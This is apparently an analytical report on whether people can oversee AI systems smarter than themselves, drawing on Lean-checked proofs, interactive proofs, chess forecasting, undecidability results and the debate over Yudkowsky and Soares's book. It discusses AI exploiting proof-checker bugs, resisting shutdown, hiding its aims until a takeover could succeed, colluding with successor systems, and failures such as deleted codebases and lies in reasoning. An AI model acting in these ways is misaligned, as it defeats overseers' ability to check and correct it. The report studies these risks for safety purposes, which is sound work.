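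People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, because the kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one they had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean, with *a*, *b* and *c* as natural numbers, gives a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

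An expert would spot that at once, but other statements are much longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. The Xena post also looks at some 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code neither states nor proves the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed so.

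The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case in this respect. It dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. But the statement of the hypothesis takes only two lines, and people had written it before the proof existed, so it could not have been tailored to the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the statement to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built and vetted.

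Within a day of the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker checked the whole proof in under four minutes on a large computer. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the shorter version proves exactly the same statements and that six checkers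 accepted it.

All of this depends on the checkers, and AI has made those harder to trust. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a system do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The people who certified the Riemann proof also ran the checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. A person's honest mistake will hardly ever trigger a checker's bug, but a system that searches for the bug might find it, much as the attacker found the weakness in KataGo's play.

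### What mathematicians still had to do

Mathematicians had written the statement, built the library and the checkers, and, in Alpöge's case, guided the search. Once they were certain the proof was correct, they still had to understand it. Alpöge's short outline made no sense to experts in the field. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

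The proof was too long for anyone to realistically read from start to finish. Alpöge said that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein, who had also run his own checks on the proof, began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but proved none of them outright and relied on the Lean code for the rest.

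People can sometimes understand proofs produced by AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. But an explanation can also mislead. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Readers who trust the written proof because of the Lean check would be relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

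How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from the result. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now delete those words without knowing why it is true. But a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem is no better off than before. Premise 3 of the opening argument held that people cannot directly judge what they do not understand. The Riemann proof doesn't refute that premise, but it shows that indirect judgement can be better than direct judgement, since seventeen million lines checked by a machine are more reliable than a few hundred pages read by three tired referees.

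### Checking without understanding

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a verifier can check claims made by a much stronger prover, even one of unlimited ability. In these interactive proofs, the verifier questions the prover about a claim. It should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover and nearly always reject a false one, no matter how the prover answers. Choosing questions at random helps the verifier because the prover cannot prepare for them.

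Suppose a machine multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gives the product as a table C. Redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes a billion small multiplications. Freivalds' check, from the 1970s, takes about three million. The verifier tosses a coin 1,000 times to get a random list *r* of zeros and ones, then multiplies B by *r*, A by the result, and C by *r*. The last two answers always agree if C is correct, but differ at least half the time if C has even one wrong entry. This is because one coin toss decides whether that entry is included in the calculation, and whatever the other tosses show, at most one of its two outcomes can make the answers agree.

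A wrong table therefore has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one check. The verifier draws a new list for each check, so a wrong table has at most a (1/2)¹⁰, or one-in-1,024, chance of passing ten. The verifier doesn't need to know how the machine found C, and the checks don't reveal it.

People are less reliable than this assumes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes the case where the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one failed check in ten. A wrong table now passes a single check 55 percent of the time, because the answers agree in 50 percent of cases and the reviewer misses a tenth of the other 50. It passes all ten checks about once in 395 attempts, more than twice as often as with a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If the reviewer overlooks three failures in ten, it passes all ten once in 74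 attempts.

A nervous reviewer makes the opposite mistake and sees a discrepancy in one out of ten checks that should pass. A correct table then survives ten checks only 35 percent of the time, and twenty checks only 12 percent. With more checks, the reviewer catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The reviewer also has less time and attention for each check, so slips may become more frequent. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still be better than one big one for the same effort, if each is easy enough to do well. In their example, five random checks of a product meet the required standard when direct multiplication does not.

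Unlike the results of most safety tests, these hold whatever strategy the AI system uses. But they take human error rates as given, and the figures in the multiplication example are assumptions. In the paper's simulations, one language model questioned another, and no people took part. Answers that got through without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. This report later covers experiments with real judges, including those on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers.

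Multiplication is also unusually easy to check by sampling, because a single wrong entry shows up in half of all possible checks. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference organiser who asks whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. To be 95 percent sure of catching it, the organiser has to check 190 of the 200, which saves little work. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that one can rewrite any formal proof so that a mistake shows up almost anywhere one looks. Nobody knows how to do that for a legal contract or an economic plan. Lean checks every step instead of sampling, which is practical because a computer does the checking.

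### Work without a proof checker

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof because two lines specified exactly what it had to prove and a trustworthy program could check it with little compute. It also helped that a failed attempt would have done no damage. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that readers had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. That must have been painful for Masullo, but it harmed nobody else.

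Ordinary software seldom has these advantages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to use AI to double their output. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is only partly reassuring, because the same share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and people only reverse a change after they notice something wrong with it. If reviewers had begun to approve changes without reading them properly, the share might have stayed just as low until the faults came to light. A test of how well reviewers understood what they had approved would be more informative, and this report discusses proposals for such audits later.

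Another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, suggests that much of the extra code does not reach users. According to MIT Sloan, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not keep pace. Slow human review might explain the difference, or much of the new code may not have been worth releasing.

Faults in code can stay hidden for a long time. In 2012 the makers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, released a version that was missing a check on the length of a message. Another developer had reviewed the change. The mistake let anyone who knew about it read passwords from a server's memory, and nobody reported it to the makers until April 2014.

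Formal proofs could prevent some of these faults. Breitner's con-leche is itself a program proved correct, and AI is making such proofs much easier to write. But con-leche must never accept a proof of something false, a requirement that fits in one sentence, whereas nobody has written down everything a hospital's record system should and should not do. Anyone who tried would face Buzzard's difficulty with the 5,600 lines of definitions, without the help of a community of experts who had spent years agreeing on what the terms mean.

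Plans are even harder to judge when their effects appear late, because the checks people can run at the time may all be sound and still miss what matters. Around 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a refrigerator coolant to replace poisonous or flammable gases. He inhaled some in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it, which showed that the new gas was neither. Repeating the demonstration could not have shown that the gas would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, as two chemists worked out in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

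## What can be known in advance about a mind smarter than the observer?

When effects take as long to appear as those of Midgley's coolant, an overseer cannot wait for the results and has to rely on what people can know beforehand. People often make good forecasts about things they don't understand, including opponents far better than they are. So even if people would not understand much of what a superintelligence does, as premise 3 holds, it doesn't follow that they could know very little about it in advance.

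### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the letter. Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, set out many of his ideas, and he named a principle after Vinge.

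Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves.

As one reader objected, a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, but a forecast made this way would arrive long after the game. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations.

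An observer can know how a game will end without being able to predict the smarter player's moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the next turn, but is confident enough of reaching the airport to have bought a plane ticket.

Chess players put numbers on this kind of confidence. A player's Elo rating goes up with wins and down with losses, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

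expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the opponent's lead in rating points, a win counts as 1, and a draw counts as a half. The expected score is 50 percent against an equal opponent (*D* = 0), 1/11 (about 9 percent) when *D* is 400, and 1/101 (about 1 percent) when *D* is 800. Someone who knows nothing about chess can therefore predict that a strong club player rated 2,000 will score about one point in a hundred games against a world-class player rated 2,800.

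The formula also covers players who have never met. If Anna is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 above Carl, Anna should score 100 game points for each one that Carl scores against her. But this works only if strength can be measured on a single scale. KataGo would easily beat the amateurs who beat the attacking program, yet the attacking program beats KataGo. No three ratings can account for all of these results. Ratings also come from games already played, so a new kind of player has no rating.

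An observer can also infer that a surprising move by a smarter player is probably a good one. Yudkowsky imagines a machine called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, with the probabilities that a human opponent would give for Deep Blue's next move. The human's forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, but the human expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move that looked unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably seen something that the human missed. Some commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. An overseer who sees a very capable system do something odd should likewise suspect that it has a good reason, though this is reassuring only if the system shares the overseer's goals.

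### Forecasting without knowing the aims

All of these forecasts assume that the player wants to win. If someone secretly set a chess program to lose, it would be very good at getting itself checkmated, and the stronger it was, the more wrong the Elo forecast would be. The passenger's confidence also depends on the friend wanting to go to the airport. If the friend were a kidnapper, knowing the city's back streets better would put the passenger in more danger.

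Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds to conclude that it was trying to win, because they could reason about how it searched through possible games without foreseeing any particular move. They had written the search themselves, whereas a neural network's aims come from its training.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers assume that it wants to reach the square, but when it gets some red paint, it paints the floor, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Both aims produced the same behaviour in the labyrinth. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also call it circular to define a system's aims as whatever it tends to bring about, since people would have to know what the system will do before they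 could say what it wants.

They are right about the robot, but the charge of circularity goes too far. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a thermostat. Someone who has never seen the dial can watch a room return to 20 degrees day after day and conclude that it will do so tomorrow, whatever the weather. This is ordinary learning from experience, and it works because tomorrow will resemble the days before it. With a superintelligence, people would have no such past observations and little assurance that its future behavior would resemble its past behavior.

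An observer can predict some things about a system without knowing its aims. In an example from Arbital, people who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. An observer may therefore be surer of a system's methods than of its goals. The easiest methods to foresee are those that suit almost any goal, and people would want to prevent most of them. They include getting more resources and, as Russell argues, avoiding being switched off.

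People can also know some of a smarter mind's limits. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that in chaotic systems a tiny error in the starting measurements soon ruins any exact forecast, however intelligent the forecaster. A superintelligence with today's thermometers could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. This restricts it less than it seems to, because a system can control an outcome without forecasting everything that affects it, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Physical limits are more useful to know. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The novice can be sure of this because the program is not connected to anything that could move the board. It is harder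 to know what a system with internet access is connected to.

### Why no test can work for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (published in 2021), proves that no test can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. The proof builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran it on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it could not be right about all programs.

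Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows:

1. Take any program *T* and run it in isolation, so that it cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a second program that first runs *T* and then, once *T* has stopped, does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm if *T* stops, and otherwise never does.
4. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, for any *T* whatever.
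5. Turing showed that no procedure can do this, so there is no perfect test for harm.

*T* could be a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Before November 2026, a perfect test for harm would have had to settle the hypothesis, which was still an open question. Alpöge's proof shows that this particular *T* will never stop, so people now know that the second program is harmless. The theorem allows this kind of proof about a single program.

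This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise want to know about a particular program, not every possible one. The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence, since the harmful program in step 2 need not be intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that people make calculators even though the same reasoning rules out a general test for whether a program is a working calculator.

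Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of every program. They conclude that even the best check would sometimes be wrong, though perhaps very rarely. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. That may be difficult, because language models with external memory can apparently carry out any computation. But as Turing noted, a person with pencil and paper could do so too, and people rarely run arbitrary programs, so being able to run any program doesn't mean a system will do so.

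A developer can also use an imperfect test that sometimes returns "don't know". If the test never passes a harmful program, and the developer runs only programs that pass, no harmful program will be run. The developer will also reject some safe programs, so it makes sense to write programs in a form the test can handle.

### Programs built to be checked

Programmers already write software that comes with a proof of correctness. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a program from 2005 that translates C code into processor instructions, with a proof that it does so correctly. CompCert took about three person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work involved. In the lecture *Lean*, de Moura (2026), chief architect of the Lean language, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The AI also proved that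 compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level.

A tester then ran the new zlib 105 million times on inputs chosen to break it (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

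Writing down what counts as harm is much harder, as it would be for a hospital's record system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal checks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It finds that software usually translates ordinary-language requirements into well-formed formal ones, but these often don't match what the person meant. This seems a bigger obstacle in practice than Turing's theorem.

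Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a standard neural network performs a fixed number of steps and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise. In principle, one could test every possible input, but even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. Every output is then acceptable to the checker, but people still have to specify a good checker, which they would find hard according to Premise 3.

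A safety proof might also stop applying once a system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could verify one fixed system. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change to its own code, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can remain certified. The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues applies here too. Developers could require a new proof for each version and keep running the old version until they had it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, and they would mean giving up some harmless improvements, but a slower system with a valid proof is still useful.

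Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that even one particular highly intelligent system may be unpredictable in principle. They reason that no thinker can know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. If people had a simple method for predicting whether a system would act safely, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result early, so no such method can exist. This argument is weak because a safety guarantee only requires knowing that a decision will stay within certain bounds, and one can know that without knowing what the decision will be. Someone reading a menu may not have chosen between pasta and ratatouille, but she already knows that she will not hurt the waiter.

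### Humans in the service of ants

Even if people knew that a superintelligence wanted to obey them, they might not know what to tell it to do. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes up this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He expects a superintelligence to have options that no human has thought of, so he cannot give an example of one. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and he writes those humans' memoirs. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts, and Conitzer assumes that they comply.

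In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals next to colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it is killed, which saddens the humans. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but they have no concept of a farm and could not understand what was happening even if the humans tried to explain. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar stories in which an AI system pursues a badly chosen goal and people could have seen the disaster coming.

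The ants would be safer with humans who may only give them information, a restriction that resembles the proposal for a "Scientist AI". These humans tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans understand it but cannot explain infectious disease to an ant, and the ants die. In another memoir, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the others, but they may not make an antifungal because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding, and many colonies collapse.

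Other humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides that ants would probably like to travel near the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. An engineer works on the spaceship. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead tried to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

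Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans. Under the two restrictive rules, the fungus kills ants it would have killed anyway. Conitzer concedes that people might settle for an arrangement like that, as long as they admit what they are giving up. His memoirs are therefore a stronger argument against expecting a superintelligence to be both fully useful and fully under instruction than against expecting it to be safe.

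### Are people in the ants' position?

Unlike ants, people have language for asking questions and science for improving their concepts. Conitzer considers whether language, culture and some help from AI could let people keep up well enough to have a useful say. He finds this more plausible than the idea that humans already happen to be near the limit of intelligence, but he sees no reason to be confident that people can understand everything important. He notes that quantum physics still defies intuition a century after physicists developed it.

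Quantum physics seems a poor example for his purpose. Physicists have used it to design lasers and transistors without grasping it intuitively, and a person who knows no physics can tell whether a laser works. People can ask for a result without knowing how anyone might achieve it. An ant could not tell its humans to keep the colony alive whatever the threat, but a person could easily give the equivalent instruction. Given such an instruction, the humans in the memoir would have been free to make the antifungal.

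Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of an eleventh-century reader who could not tell from an air conditioner's blueprint that the machine would cool a room. The reader could still ask for a cool room and feel whether the machine had provided one. But the request would not cover side effects that nobody had thought of, such as the damage Midgley's coolant did to the ozone layer.

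New options can also make the words of a request unclear. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could usually treat a patient as dead once heartbeat and breathing had stopped. Then mechanical ventilators began to keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working, and "keep the patient alive" no longer had a clear meaning. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a definition of death based on the brain, and many countries have since adopted some version of it, though people still argue about the details. People revised the concept over many years of discussion. They could probably do the same for some of the options a superintelligence might offer, such as continuing a person's life as a computer program, but not if it presented them with a hundred such puzzles a week and acted on its own answers in the meantime.

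The ant comparison also assumes a very large gap in intelligence. A system could count as a superintelligence even if a patient expert could still understand its reasons. Even if much higher intelligence is possible, as Conitzer believes, the first system to pass the human level could fall far short of it.

### When is it worth handing over a decision?

People will often have to decide whether to let a system act before they understand what it would do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models whether a principal who is unsure of an agent's aims should delegate to it at all, whereas agency theory is mostly about getting good work out of an agent. The model takes account of how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its reach (the options open to it).

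In the model, delegating every decision to an agent requires much more than delegating one kind of decision. To delegate everything, the principal must trust the agent's judgement completely, so that on learning that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least a certain amount, the principal comes to expect the same. Their aims must also match almost perfectly, because if they would rank any two actions differently, the agent could eventually have to choose between those two. People delegate a narrower set of decisions when they let financial advisers manage their savings. They do so despite the fees, since an adviser's knowledge may well be worth more than the conflict of interest costs them.

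Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a sealed box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, and he can first rule out one of the wrong values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob privately values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. His different aims reduce her average by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information adds. She would get only 1.92 on average by letting him decide, so she should decide for herself.

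With a superintelligence, both the advantage and the possible loss would be larger. Suppose a right choice is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. If a person chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, the expected value of their choice is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. For a system that shares the person's aims and is right 95 percent of the time, it is 9. But if the system's aims differ, which has probability *q*, the outcome is −100. The expected value of delegating is 9(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 9 − 109*q*, which is more than 4 only if *q* is below 5/109, or about 4.6 percent.

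Making the system more capable hardly changes the limit, which would rise only to about 5.5 percent even if the system were never wrong. The size of the worst outcome matters far more. The table shows how the limit changes, and how many trials without a failure are needed to be 95 percent confident that the true chance is below the limit.

| Outcome if the aims differ | Delegate only if the chance is below | Trials needed without a failure |
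|---|---|---|
| −20 | 17% | 16 |
| −100 | 4.6% | 64 |
| −1,000 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0005% | about 600,000 |

People who cannot find out a system's goals may therefore gain more by restricting what it can do than by waiting for a smarter version. They would still have to estimate how bad the worst outcome could be, which Conitzer's ants could not have done for anteater farms.

People normally estimate the chance of failure from experience, as when a hospital checks how many of a surgeon's last few hundred operations went wrong. Herrmann and colleagues show that a principal can learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results, but they add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If a failure is valued at −1,000,000, a single one would do more harm than all the successes could make up for. The trial numbers in the table are also valid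 only if each trial is independent and made under the same conditions as the real decision. Sixty-four small tasks given to one system are not independent, because they all test the same set of aims, and a system that pursued other aims only when the stakes were high would pass every one.

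## Do tests on weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a superintelligence could pass every small test and then fail when it mattered. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers who give an AI system the wrong aims can notice the mistake and try again only until the system is able to overpower people, because it could then stop anyone from correcting it. Developers therefore have to get the system's aims right while it is still weak, and those aims have to hold when an attempt to take over would succeed, a situation no system has ever been in.

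Nobody can directly test how a system would behave if it could take over. If a test gave the system a real chance to do so, failing the test would be the catastrophe, and if the chance were fake, a capable system might notice. Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after a system can take over "the greatest and most central difficulty" of aligning a superintelligence, in a passage that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, quotes in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

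The gap between weaker and stronger systems matters because it changes what a system could gain by behaving badly. A system that would lose any fight with people has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its aims. Barak discusses a comparison with a co-worker called Bob, whose colleagues watch him pretend to be the dictator of their town and then make him the real dictator of the country. Bob may have behaved well while pretending, but he had nothing to gain then by behaving badly.

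Engineers have met a milder form of the problem. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the less powerful Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed much faster, so a number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The official inquiry concluded that a simulated flight on the ground would have exposed the fault. Engineers fixed it, and the Ariane 5 went on to fly more than a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with AI much smarter than people, there would be no realistic test beforehand and no second attempt after a failure.

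### Does gradual progress give people more than one chance?

Barak finds this picture too "binary". AI capabilities have so far grown very quickly but continuously, and like Russell, Barak expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people. Developers already give models real work, and the jobs will get longer and carry more responsibility. Bob will be an intern, then a manager, then perhaps the actual mayor of a town. Disaster could come without warning only if every version of Bob along the way hid his intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. Barak thinks it far more likely that people will see many increasingly large failures. He allows that they might explain these failures away, but then they would have missed many chances to prevent the disaster.

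He also doubts the book's central story, in which a model called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard mathematical problems during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. He thinks a little extra training after so much earlier training should not suddenly make a well-behaved model treacherous, unless it damaged the model so badly that everyone would notice.

Clara Collier makes a related objection in a review for Asterisk magazine. She argues that the claim that people get only one chance assumes AI will improve itself so explosively that people can learn nothing about later systems from today's, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

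Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answers her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He points out that the AI in the book's story cannot improve itself much, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. He then compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Despite all their experience with spacecraft, people would have only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. Harms agrees that slow progress helps, and favours policies to bring it about. But watching a weaker AI system try to take over and fail would give people no experience with a system that could succeed.

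Harms is right that practice on harmless systems, however long, is not a second "shot" at the dangerous one. But most of Collier's point holds without that word, because people want to know how much the practice improves their chances. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid that threatened nobody, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. That was excellent practice, because a dangerous asteroid obeys the same laws of motion as a harmless one and has no aims of its own. Harms suggests that AI may differ here, though he thinks it could go either way. A model that plainly could not take over has no reason to think about how to do it, so the first dangerous system might also be the first to put much effort into scheming.

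Suppose developers build fifty versions of a system, each a little more capable than the last, and their alignment methods carry over from one version to the next 99 percent of the time. The chance that nothing ever goes wrong is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. If Barak is right, people survive the early failures and improve their methods, so only the versions built after failure becomes fatal all have to succeed. If there are ten of those, the chance that all succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, which leaves a risk of catastrophe of nearly 10 percent. If practice on the first forty versions has raised the success rate for each later step to 99.9 percent, the risk falls to about 1 percent. The benefit of gradual progress therefore depends on how much it raises that success rate. The two sides disagree about that amount, and calling progress "continuous" does not settle it.

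In the discussion under his post, Barak considers a model that hides its aims until a later generation is strong enough to act on them. He argues that such a model would have to want nothing except to take over, and would have to identify with its successors closely enough to wait for them. He expects any tendency to act covertly to show up in small ways long before it could do enormous harm, whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same from one generation to the next.

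A commenter asks whether Barak would change his mind if all scheming systems were perfect allies, indifferent to which of them took power. That is an extreme assumption, but Barak himself says that affinity between models needs study. The commenter also describes how studying weaker systems might stop being useful too early. This could happen if every scheming system above a certain level of ability could reliably hide its aims, but takeover became feasible only at a much higher level. People could then catch and study only the systems that are bad at hiding, which may differ from the good hiders in other ways too. Barak mentions a trend of AI completing tasks four times as long each year. If hiding became reliable in systems that can do a month's work, and takeover feasible in systems that can do sixteen months' work, people would see no signs of scheming for about two years before takeover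 became feasible.

Another commenter proposes a standard that developers could try to meet now. Before building more capable models, they should nearly eliminate the failures of current ones, including improper refusals, deleted codebases, and lies in a model's written reasoning. Methods that work "well enough" on easy cases may not be good enough for hard ones. The events of 2026 show that developers have not met this standard, and meeting it would not prove that the methods carry over to more capable models.

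### What a clean record proves

Statistics can show how much confidence a record of good behaviour deserves. If a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance is below 5 percent when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so a clean record lets us reject those rates with 95 percent confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.) After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. But a system with that record that makes a million decisions a day could still fail about a thousand times daily.

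This bound holds only if real use resembles the trials. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. Suppose that a share *s* of real situations is of a kind that no trial covered. At worst, the system fails in every one of them, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly

3/*n* + *s*

With 3,000 clean trials and *s* at 1 percent, the bound is 1.1 percent. With 30,000 clean trials it falls to 1.01 percent, and with three million to 1.0001 percent. More trials of the same kind can't bring it below 1 percent.

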